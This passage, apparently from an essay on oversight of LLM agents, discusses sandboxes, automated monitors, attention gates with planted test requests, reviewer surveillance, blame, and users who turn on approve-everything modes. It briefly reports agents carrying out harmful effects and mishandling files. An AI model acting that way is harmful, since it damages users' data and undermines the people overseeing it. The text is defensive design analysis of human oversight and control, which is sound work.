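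Sandboxes need even less attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The protection depends on someone configuring the sandbox correctly, and every new capability adds to that work. A sandbox also cannot contain actions meant to affect the outside world, such as sending an email.

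Tracking where data came from can help with those. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor behind their prompt as an automatic block, with no people involved. It cut the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, but interfered slightly with legitimate tasks.

The preferred order is to contain what the sandbox can contain, make the rest reversible where possible, and then run an automated review. Verified attention is reserved for what remains, mainly disclosures, large payments, changes to who has access, and choices that depend on what the user wants. For a typical user, that may be fewer than ten actions a day.

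### Surveillance, ritual, blame and looser tools

Mitchell and colleagues recommend measuring reviewers' attention by tracking review times and planting errors, but they accept that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also warn that people may learn to satisfy the measurement without paying attention. For example, a reviewer who knows that fast approvals look bad can wait ten seconds before clicking.

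A gate can limit worker surveillance partly by collecting less data. The evidence for gaze tracking is weak, so the gate should work nearly as well with the webcam off. The software can use planted tests to calculate a team average and delete individual results. Some employers will still want those individual results. American airport screeners whose monthly scores on planted images fall below a set standard must take remedial training, and a bank might want the same for staff who approve payments.

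A second objection is that the gate will become a formality. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Green (2022), who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers and concluded that people were generally unable to perform the functions the policies gave them. The same work reports that its author audited their own approval queue and that the queue failed.

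The objection holds for any gate that nobody tests, but a measured catch rate gives the developer a reason to act. If users catch only 15% of the planted requests for a certain kind of action, keeping the same prompt would give everyone false confidence. The developer should stop counting the users' approval as a safeguard and should block the action, make it reversible or redesign the prompt.

The third objection concerns blame. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users now carry almost all of the burden of oversight but lack the means to do it well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, cites Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", a term for people who take the blame when machines they barely controlled fail. An attention gate could make this worse, because its log could be taken as proof that the user had read and understood the request.

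The driving cases offer a partial answer, since neither NHTSA nor the Florida jury treated a driver's misuse as enough to clear Tesla. By the same reasoning, a developer should not avoid liability just because the user clicked to approve, if the prompt hid the relevant facts or the developer's own tests showed that most people miss such requests. Courts have not yet settled this for agents, but the argument is a reason for the log to record what the user saw as well as what the user chose.

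Organisations can also take some of the burden off individuals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that independent auditors interview the team behind a piece of AI research to check that some responsible person understands every key aspect. If nobody does, the auditors can delay the work, and the team can appeal. Such interviews would be far too slow for everyday agents, but a company could use something similar before it lets an agent handle payroll.

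A strict gate may drive people to tools without one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on a mode that approves everything. Some did so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Prompts that showed a command without its effects contributed to the incidents in 31 reports.

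No developer can stop a user from installing a rival's agent. An employer can restrict which agents reach its systems, and a bank or shop can require its own confirmation whichever agent makes the request. Without such controls, the gate has to be tolerable enough that people leave it on. This favours the ten-prompt design over the 200-prompt one even if both are equally safe when left on, because users are less likely to switch it off.
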